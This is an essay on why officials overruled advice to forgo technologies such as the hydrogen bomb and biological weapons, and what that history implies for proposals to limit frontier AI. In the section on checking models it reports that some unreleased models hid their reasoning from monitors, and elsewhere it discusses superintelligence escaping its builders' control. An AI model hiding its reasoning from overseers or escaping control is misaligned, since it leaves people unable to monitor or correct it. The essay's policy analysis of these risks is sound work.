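Officials usually gave competition as their reason for going ahead. That explains the hydrogen bomb and MIRVs well, but other cases poorly. British ministers wanted a bomb at least as much to stand up to the United States as to deter the Soviet Union. Congress dropped the American supersonic airliner while Concorde was making test flights, and Nixon gave up biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War. Axon put face recognition on police cameras even though its main competitor was holding back.

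Governments responded differently when they knew little about a rival's weapons programs. In October 1949, John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, told the laboratory that its ignorance of Soviet efforts was "so nearly complete" that it should stop assuming any timetable for them. Galison and Bernstein quote his conclusion that only resources should limit the pace of American work. Twenty years later, the CIA also knew very little about Soviet biological weapons, but the United States gave up its own.

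The two groups of officials differed over what a Soviet lead would mean. The National Security Council paper NSC 68 predicted that if the Soviet Union developed a thermonuclear weapon first, the risk of Soviet pressure or an attack would be "greatly increased". In 1969 the Secretary of Defense told Nixon that biological weapons did not deter anyone. Rivalry therefore seems to have counted against the advice mainly when officials believed coming second would be dangerous.

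### Experts outside their field, and experts who disagree

The Joint Chiefs warned the Secretary of Defense in 1949 that the scientists had exceeded their jurisdiction by suggesting strategic policy, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Strauss told Truman that his own agency, the AEC, had similar limits. It could judge whether the weapon was feasible and how efficiently it would use fissionable material, but the Defense Department should judge its military value and the State Department its effect on friendly nations. He then added that, in his opinion, the weapon might be critically useful against a large army.

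The memorandum Lilienthal sent to Truman took the opposite view. The commissioners wrote that in this case their role should be "more than that of experts" on cost and feasibility. Smyth, the physicist among them, admitted in his own statement that he lacked "special competence" in such questions and doubted whether even the wisest people could predict events.

Almost everyone in the debate went beyond their expertise, so that cannot explain who lost. Teller was no more an expert on war than Conant was, and the Joint Chiefs offered views on morality. PSAC went well beyond science in 1969 when it recommended giving up a whole class of weapons, and Nixon agreed. John McCloy's committee on MIRVs lost even though it included two members who knew strategy, a former NATO commander and a former Secretary of the Air Force. Officials seem to have complained about advisers exceeding their expertise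 mostly when they already disliked the advice.

Disagreement among experts is a better explanation, though it has exceptions too. Galison and Bernstein list who was on each side in late January 1950. Lilienthal, eight of the nine GAC members and many well-known scientists opposed the Super. Its supporters included the military leaders, most of McMahon's committee, most of the physicists at Los Alamos, and prominent scientists mainly from Berkeley, Chicago and Princeton. The mathematician John von Neumann also supported it, and Oppenheimer remembered him saying that no weapon could be too large. Truman could find eminent scientists to support him whichever way he decided.

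But advisers who agreed with each other were also overruled. In 1969 the officials and the outside experts who reviewed the supersonic airliner both strongly criticized it, but Nixon went ahead anyway. All eight members of OpenAI's council warned against sexual content, but the company kept working on it.

Disagreement among scientists may have mattered more for carrying out the decision than for making it. The commissioners told Truman that an all-out programme would need the scientific community's support, which they doubted it would get unless leading scientists backed the policy. If every competent physicist had refused to help, Truman's order could have failed to produce a hydrogen bomb. But enough were willing from the start, and by 1952 Fermi, Rabi and Bethe were helping too.

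### Secrecy and sponsors

The three most secret decisions, the two about the hydrogen bomb and the British one about the atomic bomb, all went against the advice. In November 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called any decision or action on the hydrogen bomb "a military secret of the highest classification".

Openness alone did not ensure that the advice was followed. Opponents of MIRVs had a public debate and won an overwhelming vote in the Senate, but Nixon deployed the weapon anyway. He gave up biological weapons after reading confidential papers and holding a closed meeting. The airliner case suggests that secrecy matters most when the legislature has the power to stop a project. Congress could refuse to pay for the aircraft and had enough public information to judge it, whereas the Senate's vote on MIRVs did not bind the president. In Britain, Parliament controlled the money but did not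 know what it was paying for.

Whether a technology had a powerful sponsor explains more of the outcomes. Nixon's decisions are the nearest thing here to a controlled comparison, because the same president received advice against three technologies within two years. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs and the Transportation Department wanted the airliner, and Nixon kept both. The Secretary of Defense wanted to end the biological weapons program and the Joint Chiefs resisted only weakly, so Nixon ended it. Nixon's temperament and distrust of the Soviet Union can hardly explain the difference, since they were the same each time. DuBridge advised him against both the airliner and biological weapons, but Nixon followed only the advice on biological weapons, which the responsible department supported.

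A sponsor may also be defending an organisation. McMahon told Truman that if Los Alamos could not go far into thermonuclear work, he did not know what the laboratory would do after a few years. He meant that the country would be limiting its military progress, but the staff of a laboratory that is running out of work also have their own reasons to want a new weapon.

The airliner is the main exception, since it had the support of three presidents, Boeing and two powerful senators and still lost. A sponsor's influence is also hard to separate from the merits of the technology, because departments press hardest for what they find useful. The Pentagon's weak defence of biological weapons, for example, partly reflected its low opinion of them.

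### Small steps

According to Schilling's *The H-Bomb Decision* (1961), Truman chose the smallest step that would relieve the pressure on him. He announced the decision "in the lowest possible key", according to The New York Review of Books. British ministers approved their bomb one plant at a time, and Edmonton police called their trial of Axon's cameras a proof of concept.

Once a project has begun, its progress becomes a reason to expand it. In 1952 Acting Secretary of Defense Foster called recent developments in thermonuclear weapons "so significant" that the special committee of the National Security Council should look at the effort again. He called for "intensification" in the title of his memorandum, and did not need to argue again that the country should have the weapon.

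But the same approach failed with the airliner, when Nixon promised prototypes without committing to production and Congress refused to pay for them. Advisers also proposed small, reversible steps of their own. Smyth suggested an early review of any decision not to build the Super, the 1952 panel asked only for a delay, and McCloy's committee wanted a temporary standstill. Officials rejected or ignored all three. The two companies were more willing to wait. Axon agreed not to sell face recognition "at this time", and OpenAI postponed its feature.

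Proposing a small step mostly helps the side that wants to continue what is already happening. Los Alamos was already studying the Super, so Truman could describe it as existing work, and a pause would have needed more justification than an acceleration. Nobody at Axon was adding face matching to a product in 2019, so the company could wait without stopping any work.

### Whether something else would do

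Decision-makers found it easier to forgo a technology when they thought they could manage without it. Airlines already had ordinary jets, the United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and chemists could study mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium. But substitutes were also available in the cases where the advice was not followed. The United States had fission bombs in 1949 and plenty of missiles in 1969, and from 1949 Britain had an American promise of protection.

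In those cases the people in charge did not accept the substitute. The General Advisory Committee's majority wrote that reprisals with fission bombs would be "comparably effective to the use of a super". McMahon replied that if an enemy used a few Supers against the United States, the whole American stock of fission bombs might fall "pitifully short" of doing equal damage. Lilienthal thought the difference in damage the two weapons could do to the Soviet Union was "not significant". The two men had access to much of the same information, but McMahon compared the areas destroyed, while Lilienthal asked whether the Soviet Union would already be deterred without the Super.

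This explanation fits more of the cases than the others do, but it can easily become circular. If the only evidence that officials rejected a substitute is that they built the new weapon, their rejection can't explain why they built it. The evidence has to come from before the decision, as it does for the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs called a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb intolerable two months before Truman decided, and Nixon's officials had written down their doubts about biological weapons by October 1969.

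### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how much the disagreement over substitutes mattered. The numbers are invented, and nobody used them in 1949. Suppose the United States scores the four possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers being better:

| | Soviet Union forgoes the Super | Soviet Union builds it |
|---|---|---|
| United States forgoes it | 10 | 0 |
| United States builds it | 8 | 4 |

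Suppose also that if the United States builds the Super, the Soviet Union has a 0.9 probability of building it too. The expected value of building is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4.

Let *p* be the probability that the Soviet Union holds back if the United States does. The expected value of forgoing the bomb is *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0, or 10*p*. Forgoing is better only if *p* is above 0.44, so the United States would need almost even odds of Soviet restraint.

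If fission bombs are an adequate answer to a Soviet Super, being the only country to forgo the Super is worth 4 instead of 0, the same as when both countries have it. The expected value of forgoing it becomes 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 6*p*, which is better than 4.4 if *p* is above 1/15, or about 0.07.

The GAC and the Joint Chiefs disagreed about the value of forgoing the bomb if the Soviets built it. The Chiefs, who called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable", in effect put that value at 0 or lower, while the GAC put it close to 4. They could therefore have given Truman opposite advice even if they had made the same guess about Stalin.

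Smyth went further than the second version of the model. He doubted that Supers would give the United States a military advantage even if the Soviet Union had them, and he thought building them would harm the country's standing. If he was right, being the only side to forgo the bomb could be worth more than 4.4, and the United States should have forgone it whatever it expected Stalin to do. If the value were exactly 4, unconditional renunciation would still make sense only if there was a small chance of Soviet restraint.

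The commissioners warned that delivery by ship might make the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union, which could lower the value of both countries building. If that value falls from 4 to 2, building is worth only 2.6 and the required probability falls from 0.44 to 0.26. But Soviet ships would be just as dangerous if the United States had no Super, so the value of forgoing alone should fall too, from 0 to −2, which raises the required probability to 0.38. American vulnerability is therefore a weaker argument for restraint than it first appears.

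| Assumption | Value of building | Required probability of Soviet restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| Forgoing alone is worth 4 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| Forgoing alone is worth −10 | 4.4 | 0.72 |
| Forgoing alone is worth 3, because the United States can catch up | 4.4 | 0.20 |
| Both outcomes with a Soviet bomb are worse by 2 | 2.6 | 0.38 |

The fourth row shows how detecting tests could help. If the United States notices a Soviet test and then builds its own Super, it is behind only temporarily, so unilaterally forgoing the bomb is less harmful. Herbert York later argued that this would have been safe. McMahon doubted that such a warning would help a country that was far behind, so he would have left the value at 0.

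The probability of Soviet restraint, *p*, still matters. Strauss doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American promise not to build the Super, and Andrei Sakharov thought Stalin would have gone ahead regardless. At *p* = 0.1, forgoing the Super is worth 1 in the first version of the model, far less than building it, and 4.6 in the second, just above the 4.4 for building. At *p* = 0.05, building is far better in the first version and slightly better in the second. So if Sakharov was right, even someone who accepted the GAC's view of fission bombs had only a narrow case for unconditional renunciation.

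The model works reasonably well for biological weapons, because the United States lost little by giving them up alone and did not need to know what the Soviet Union would do. It works badly for Britain, because ministers wanted a bomb in large part for influence over the Americans, which Soviet restraint would not have given them. It also treats a government as one person with one set of scores, but Truman's advisers disagreed about the scores. Anyone can make the model fit a past decision by choosing suitable numbers.

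### Technologies that nobody built

The known cases probably overrepresent those in which advisers were overruled, because historians can more easily find disputes over weapons that were built. The hydrogen bomb left hearings, memoirs and declassified minutes, while a proposal that officials quietly dropped may have left one memorandum in a closed file.

This could distort more than the overall count. Suppose advisers recommended forgoing 100 military and 100 civilian technologies, and decision-makers followed the advice half the time in each group. Historians later learn about 80 per cent of the defeats. They also learn about 40 per cent of the civilian successes, but only 10 per cent of the military ones because more of the files are secret. These are the cases they would know about:

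| | Defeats | Successes | Share that were defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Civilian | 40 | 20 | 67% |

They would conclude that advisers usually lose, and lose most often over weapons. Both conclusions would be wrong.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, collected about 160 candidate examples of technologies that people delayed, held back from or abandoned. He said that many need much more analysis, and he describes his ratings of how strong the restraint was as subjective. He set out the argument in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

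Many of his examples do not involve a decision to forgo anything. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, seemingly because nobody had thought of it. For centuries, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other examples are closer to the cases here. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built, and concerns about risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft.

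Maas also writes that countries abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. This suggests that Britain's decision to keep going was less typical than it seems when compared only with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. But the figure does not show how many of the countries that stopped were following expert advice.

Governments can also give up a weapon that their advisers did not oppose. Galison and Bernstein report that the GAC's 1949 report endorsed preparation for radiological warfare, which uses radioactive material to contaminate an area. According to Maas, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned such weapons. The United States did build the hydrogen bomb, which the committee had opposed.

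People may also misread the cases they do find. Maas points out that when a country gives up a promising technology, people later assume that it would never have worked. This could easily have happened with the hydrogen bomb. The design the GAC considered in 1949 turned out to be a failure. If Truman had followed the advice and nobody had discovered the later design, historians might now describe the Super as an impractical idea that the United States sensibly dropped.

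Maas concludes that the record of restraint is better than one would expect from rational self-interest. His survey refutes the claim that governments never give up a strategically promising technology, but it cannot show how often they do, because there is no matching list of all the technologies they considered and then built.

### The limits of ten cases

Ten cases are too few to separate the seven explanations tested above: rivalry, experts leaving their field, divided experts, secrecy, sponsors, small steps and substitutes. Even if each were only present or absent, they could combine in 128 ways, and ten cases can cover at most ten of those. Several of these factors also tend to occur together. The decisions about the hydrogen bomb combined a feared rival, strong sponsors and heavy secrecy, so they cannot show which of the three mattered most.

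The cases are not independent either. Nixon made three of the decisions, and DuBridge was involved in three. The 1952 panel revived an idea from 1949, and two of the company cases come from Axon. Eight of the ten cases are American, and none comes from the Soviet Union or China, where advisers may have faced different pressures.

Classifying the outcomes also took judgement. The supersonic airliner counts as a success because Congress stopped it, but it would count as a defeat if the question were only whether the president listened. Axon's promise on face recognition counts as a success although it lasted only six years. Reclassifying those two cases as defeats would leave only two successes, biological weapons and mirror bacteria, and the outcome for mirror bacteria is still undecided.

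A fairer test would start from the advice instead of the outcome. Historians could take every recommendation PSAC made between 1957 and 1973, including those about now-forgotten technologies, and count how many the presidents followed.

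## What the cases imply for proposals to limit AI

Historians could not yet add artificial intelligence to such a count, because no official advisory body appears to have recommended forgoing an AI capability. Governments told the UN's scientific panel on AI to be non-prescriptive, and the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Some official bodies have recommended banning particular uses of AI. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group wanted a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. Capability restraint instead limits how powerful AI systems may become, whatever people use them for.

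At least one official body has recommended the opposite of limiting AI. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is at least as good as people at all mental tasks.

Calls to limit AI have come from campaigners, from researchers acting on their own, and recently from the heads of the companies that build it. No government asked for their advice, so a government that ignores it is not overruling its advisers. The US government had not asked for James Franck's advice in 1945 either.

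### What each proposal would forbid

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose it if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

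Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair objection to pausing for laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, which takes years however weak the models are.

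In October 2025 the same charity published a much shorter statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support. The statement did not say who would enforce the ban. It also did not say whether one country should stop if others carried on, so it could mean either conditional or unconditional renunciation.

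(The word has since acquired a second meaning. In September 2026 Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported. In that sense, a ban on superintelligence would cover every chatbot.)

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants a halt to AI development, drafted a full treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored those above 10²². The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly 20 times the proposed limit. Members would also move their AI chips into monitored sites and ban research that leads towards superintelligence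 or makes compliance harder to check. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development could resume safely, which might take decades.

Company leaders have asked for less than a halt. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to give outside evaluators permanent access, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments to seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

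On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that cheated.

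OpenAI had been more definite about inspection in 2023. The forum post *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI* reports that the company thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and audit any project above a certain threshold.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | For how long | On what condition | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
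| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All key developers stop | Not named |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not stated | Not named |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Until it is safe, perhaps decades | The United States and China both join | Treaty inspectors, who would track chips |
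| Amodei, September 2026 | Progress faster than agreed rates | While safety work catches up | Evaluators: none. Limits on pace: other companies take part | Evaluators inside each company |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Passing a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Until the laboratory shows them | Other laboratories agree | Not named |

Only the statement and the treaty are proposals to forgo a technology, and both allow that decision to be reversed. The other three proposals would postpone the technology.

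### Measuring how capable a model is

A limit on capability needs a measure that every laboratory accepts. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid models that score *below* an agreed number. Laboratories would have to use the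 same text and allow for the different ways their models divide it into tokens.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although they showed competitors where the company stood. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, the evaluation group, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power. Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips, and perplexity reflects those gains.

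Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes the models capable. Loss is also easy to game, and capping it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which it does not cover.

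In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If that held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap, or 16 to 34 months across the interval. Ivanov treats halving the speed as the most a cap could achieve, because companies that could not improve one stage of training would put more into the others.

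A cap on perplexity would therefore slow AI without holding it at a fixed level. That might satisfy Amodei, but it would not satisfy people who want to prohibit superintelligence.

### The case against restraint

Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he has also stated the main arguments against stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

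The point about authoritarian states is the one McMahon made in 1949 about a different rival. It is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but under the draft treaty other countries would stop too. To reject the treaty on these grounds, Amodei would need to show that China would refuse it or cheat undetected. He thinks verification would be hard, but he wants American officials to try for an agreement.

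The benefits matter more with AI than in the weapons cases. Truman could have refused the hydrogen bomb without depriving anyone of a medicine. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gave a similar reason for building the technology, saying it would lead to "a much better world than what we can imagine today". If they are right, each year of delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

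The number of lives lost to delayed medical research would depend on where the limit is set. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would stop companies from training replacements for the models they sell now, whereas a threshold well above today's models would not affect most medical research. Supporters of a limit can also reply that a cure delayed by two years would still save lives, while a loss of control over AI might be permanent. How persuasive that reply is depends on the strength of the evidence that control is at risk.

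OpenAI also argued in 2023 that, because the cost of building superintelligence was falling and more developers were trying, stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The argument is more convincing about the long run than about the next few years, because the largest training runs still need enormous numbers of specialised chips.

### American and Chinese policy

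The American government prefers to leave restraint to the companies. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Its references to possible future laws are vague. Amodei signed the accord but called it "a start". The same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI.

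China's leaders sound more cautious, but they are also promoting AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, on a visit to Washington that month, said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Yet in August 2025 China's State Council had set a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030.

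Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed during the visit to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover how to test advanced models before release. But according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Neither country has promised to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

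Trump and Xi went a little further at their next meeting, in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule limits how AI is used but leaves both countries free to build whatever they like.

How long the United States can wait depends on how close China is. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

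Comparing one site with another does not measure two countries' total capacity. A company with fewer chips can also partly make up the shortfall with better methods, some of which its rivals publish. Still, the figure suggests that the United States could accept a short delay without losing its lead, which is what Herbert York argued about the hydrogen bomb. It is weaker evidence about a ten-year delay, because Huawei may make many more chips by then.

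### Checking computing power or checking models

Inspectors could try to verify a limit by monitoring the chips or testing the models. Monitoring the chips resembles counting missile silos, because large data centres are hard to hide. A private research group can estimate the size of one in Inner Mongolia, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as they could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Inspectors would need records from the chips or access to the building.

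A fixed ceiling on computing power also weakens as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve six times in four years, so a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken 64 times as many. That is about three times the estimated number of operations used to train GPT-4. The draft treaty bans some research for this reason. But researchers can work in small groups on ordinary computers, so enforcing that ban would be more like finding a secret anthrax laboratory than detecting a missile test.

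The wartime bomb projects ran into both difficulties. Ord notes that by 1945 the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but there was too much low-grade ore for such control to last. Separating uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, partly because its engineers had given up on centrifuges. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and these were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. An inspector in 1946 who looked only for enormous separation plants would soon have been using an outdated sign of a bomb project. Chips are harder to make than uranium ore is to mine, so controls on them may last longer.

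Tests of the models directly measure what people worry about. But inspectors would need access to each model, and some unreleased models have already hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. A company also can't test a finished model until it exists, and by then an employee or a thief could copy it. For AI, the "point of no return" that worried opponents of multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) may therefore come during training.

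Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to deal with this problem. They would have much the same access as employees and would examine both how companies train their models and the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The arrangement could work well among American companies, but China seems unlikely to let American evaluators work inside Huawei, and the United States seems unlikely to let Chinese evaluators work inside American companies. The Soviet government turned down much less intrusive inspections in the missile talks.

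### Substitutes, sponsors and who decides

Every proposal except the 2025 statement depends at least partly on other developers taking part. Conditional advice did worse in the earlier cases. Amodei avoids part of this problem by making the first step unconditional. Anthropic can admit evaluators whatever OpenAI does, and admitting them makes later promises easier to check.

The level of the first limit would matter as much as the principle. A threshold above every existing model would forbid nothing today, so companies could accept it as easily as Axon gave up face recognition in 2019. If only the leading company had already passed the threshold, the limit would be as one-sided as the American MIRV offer of 1970, and rivals would have good reason to refuse it.

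A company could manage without more capable AI if its competitors stopped too, because it would still have products to sell. A government could manage only if today's AI were an adequate answer to a rival's superintelligence. The GAC could at least argue that fission bombs were an adequate answer to the Super. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain why that argument is harder to make about AI. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little, but nobody can identify a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. In the numerical model of the hydrogen bomb decision, the adequacy of fission bombs against a rival's Super had the largest effect on how much a country had to trust its rival for restraint to make sense.

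A government that built a hydrogen bomb could control it. If superintelligence would escape its builder's control, building it first would bring no advantage, and building it in response to a rival would offer no protection. A government that believed this would still be in danger if it stopped alone, so it would have every reason to want a joint limit. Much of the dispute over restraint is therefore about how likely a loss of control is, and China may not share the American view.

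The sponsors of the AI proposals are more promising. Nixon gave up biological weapons when his own Secretary of Defense asked him to, and in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies are asking for limits on their own industry. Their companies have also accepted some disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay at Anthropic.

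The motives of company leaders who propose limits on AI are open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A company in the lead gains if everyone slows down together. Mixed motives need not defeat a proposal, since Melvin Laird wanted to give up biological weapons partly to protect chemical ones. But they are a good reason not to let the leading companies choose the threshold.

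Altman and Brockman accept that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't name an institution to make that decision. Companies that want to make it together may not be able to. Amodei says some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on.

Opponents of the American airliner could stop it by blocking public money in one chamber of Congress, but private investors pay for AI. Companies can keep training models unless opponents pass a new law, which requires winning both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

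### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why nuclear technology in the 1940s is a poor comparison for AI. Among them, nuclear technology had little proven economic value and governments owned it, while AI is already in use around the world and mostly private companies develop it. They add that AI's risks are harder to see. By 1946 everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas the danger of an AI accident is subtle and theoretical, and can sound far-fetched. AI accidents may also be harder to prevent because AI, unlike a bomb, can adapt to its surroundings.

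AI has also advanced gradually, with no single test that everyone would consider decisive. The 1952 panel could ask Truman to postpone one explosion on one date. An AI company releases several models a year, each somewhat better than the last, and there may never be a day on which its executives decide to build superintelligence. The British bomb, which was approved step by step, is the closer comparison. Thresholds like those Altman and Brockman want would create specific points at which a decision had to be made, but only if the laboratories set the thresholds before reaching them.

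Some differences may make restraint easier. Writing in 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and that their interests conflicted less. The argument over AI is also more public than the one over the Super was. Anyone may criticise OpenAI's plans, although outsiders cannot examine its unreleased models.

### What scholars take from the nuclear history

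Zaidi and Dafoe studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. In March 1946 consultants led by Oppenheimer helped the State Department draft a plan for an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the industry. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. His version would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy the bombs first, and the talks failed by the end of the year.

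They conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They still find it somewhat encouraging that a proposal that would normally have looked naive became American policy, and that officials who thought mainly in terms of national power supported it, though some did so cynically. They also warn that a country that attempts cooperation can lose strategic, political and technological advantages. Because they treat the episode as a single case that could have ended differently, they draw lessons more from how officials formed their views than from the outcome.

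Ord compares the wartime efforts of five powers to build the bomb, which he calls "something of a natural experiment". Political commitment made an enormous difference to how they did. The United States spent about $15 million in three years under a badly run committee, then $1.8 billion in the next three, after scientists persuaded Washington to back the project. Ord's evidence also shows how hard it is to hold back an idea. Within about a week of the news of fission reaching the public, three physicists independently saw that a chain reaction was possible, and Leo Szilard could not persuade the French team to keep its results quiet. Ord thinks the bomb's history offers useful warnings about AI but not a detailed guide.

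Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that in two supposed arms races, the United States mainly sped up a dangerous technology by itself. American scientists in the 1940s and defence analysts in the late 1950s thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy. But Germany had decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided in 1958 not to build large numbers of its early long-range missiles.

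Ord thinks the scientists who started the wartime race acted reasonably on what they knew, while Belfield puts more weight on the consequences of their mistake. Both can be right, because it can be reasonable to start a race on thin evidence but unreasonable to continue after better evidence arrives. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Belfield's lesson applies less when a rival really is developing the technology, as the Soviet Union was with the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and Chinese companies are with advanced AI. For AI, it is more useful to ask how far behind those companies are, which governments can investigate.

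Zaidi and Dafoe are less hopeful than Belfield that better information would be enough. In their account, officials improvise, with poor information, short-term aims and concern for domestic politics. Truman's seven-minute meeting on the hydrogen bomb fits that description.

### Features that the cases favour

In these cases, the clearest advantage a proposal could have was a sponsor inside the organisation that would have to give something up. Support from Altman and Amodei is therefore worth more than another open letter. An agreement with China would need a sponsor in the American government, and there isn't one yet.

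The cases give nearly as much support to a limit that leaves decision-makers with something they already consider good enough. Advocates of restraint would do better to show officials that existing or specialised AI can meet a particular military or medical need than to repeat that superintelligence is dangerous. So far, few officials have said what they think of the substitutes for superintelligence.

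The cases moderately support limiting a technology early. Scientists have found it easy to forgo mirror bacteria, which nobody can make, and MIRVs became much harder to ban once American engineers had nearly finished testing them. This favours agreeing now on limits above the level of existing models, even though they would at first forbid nothing.

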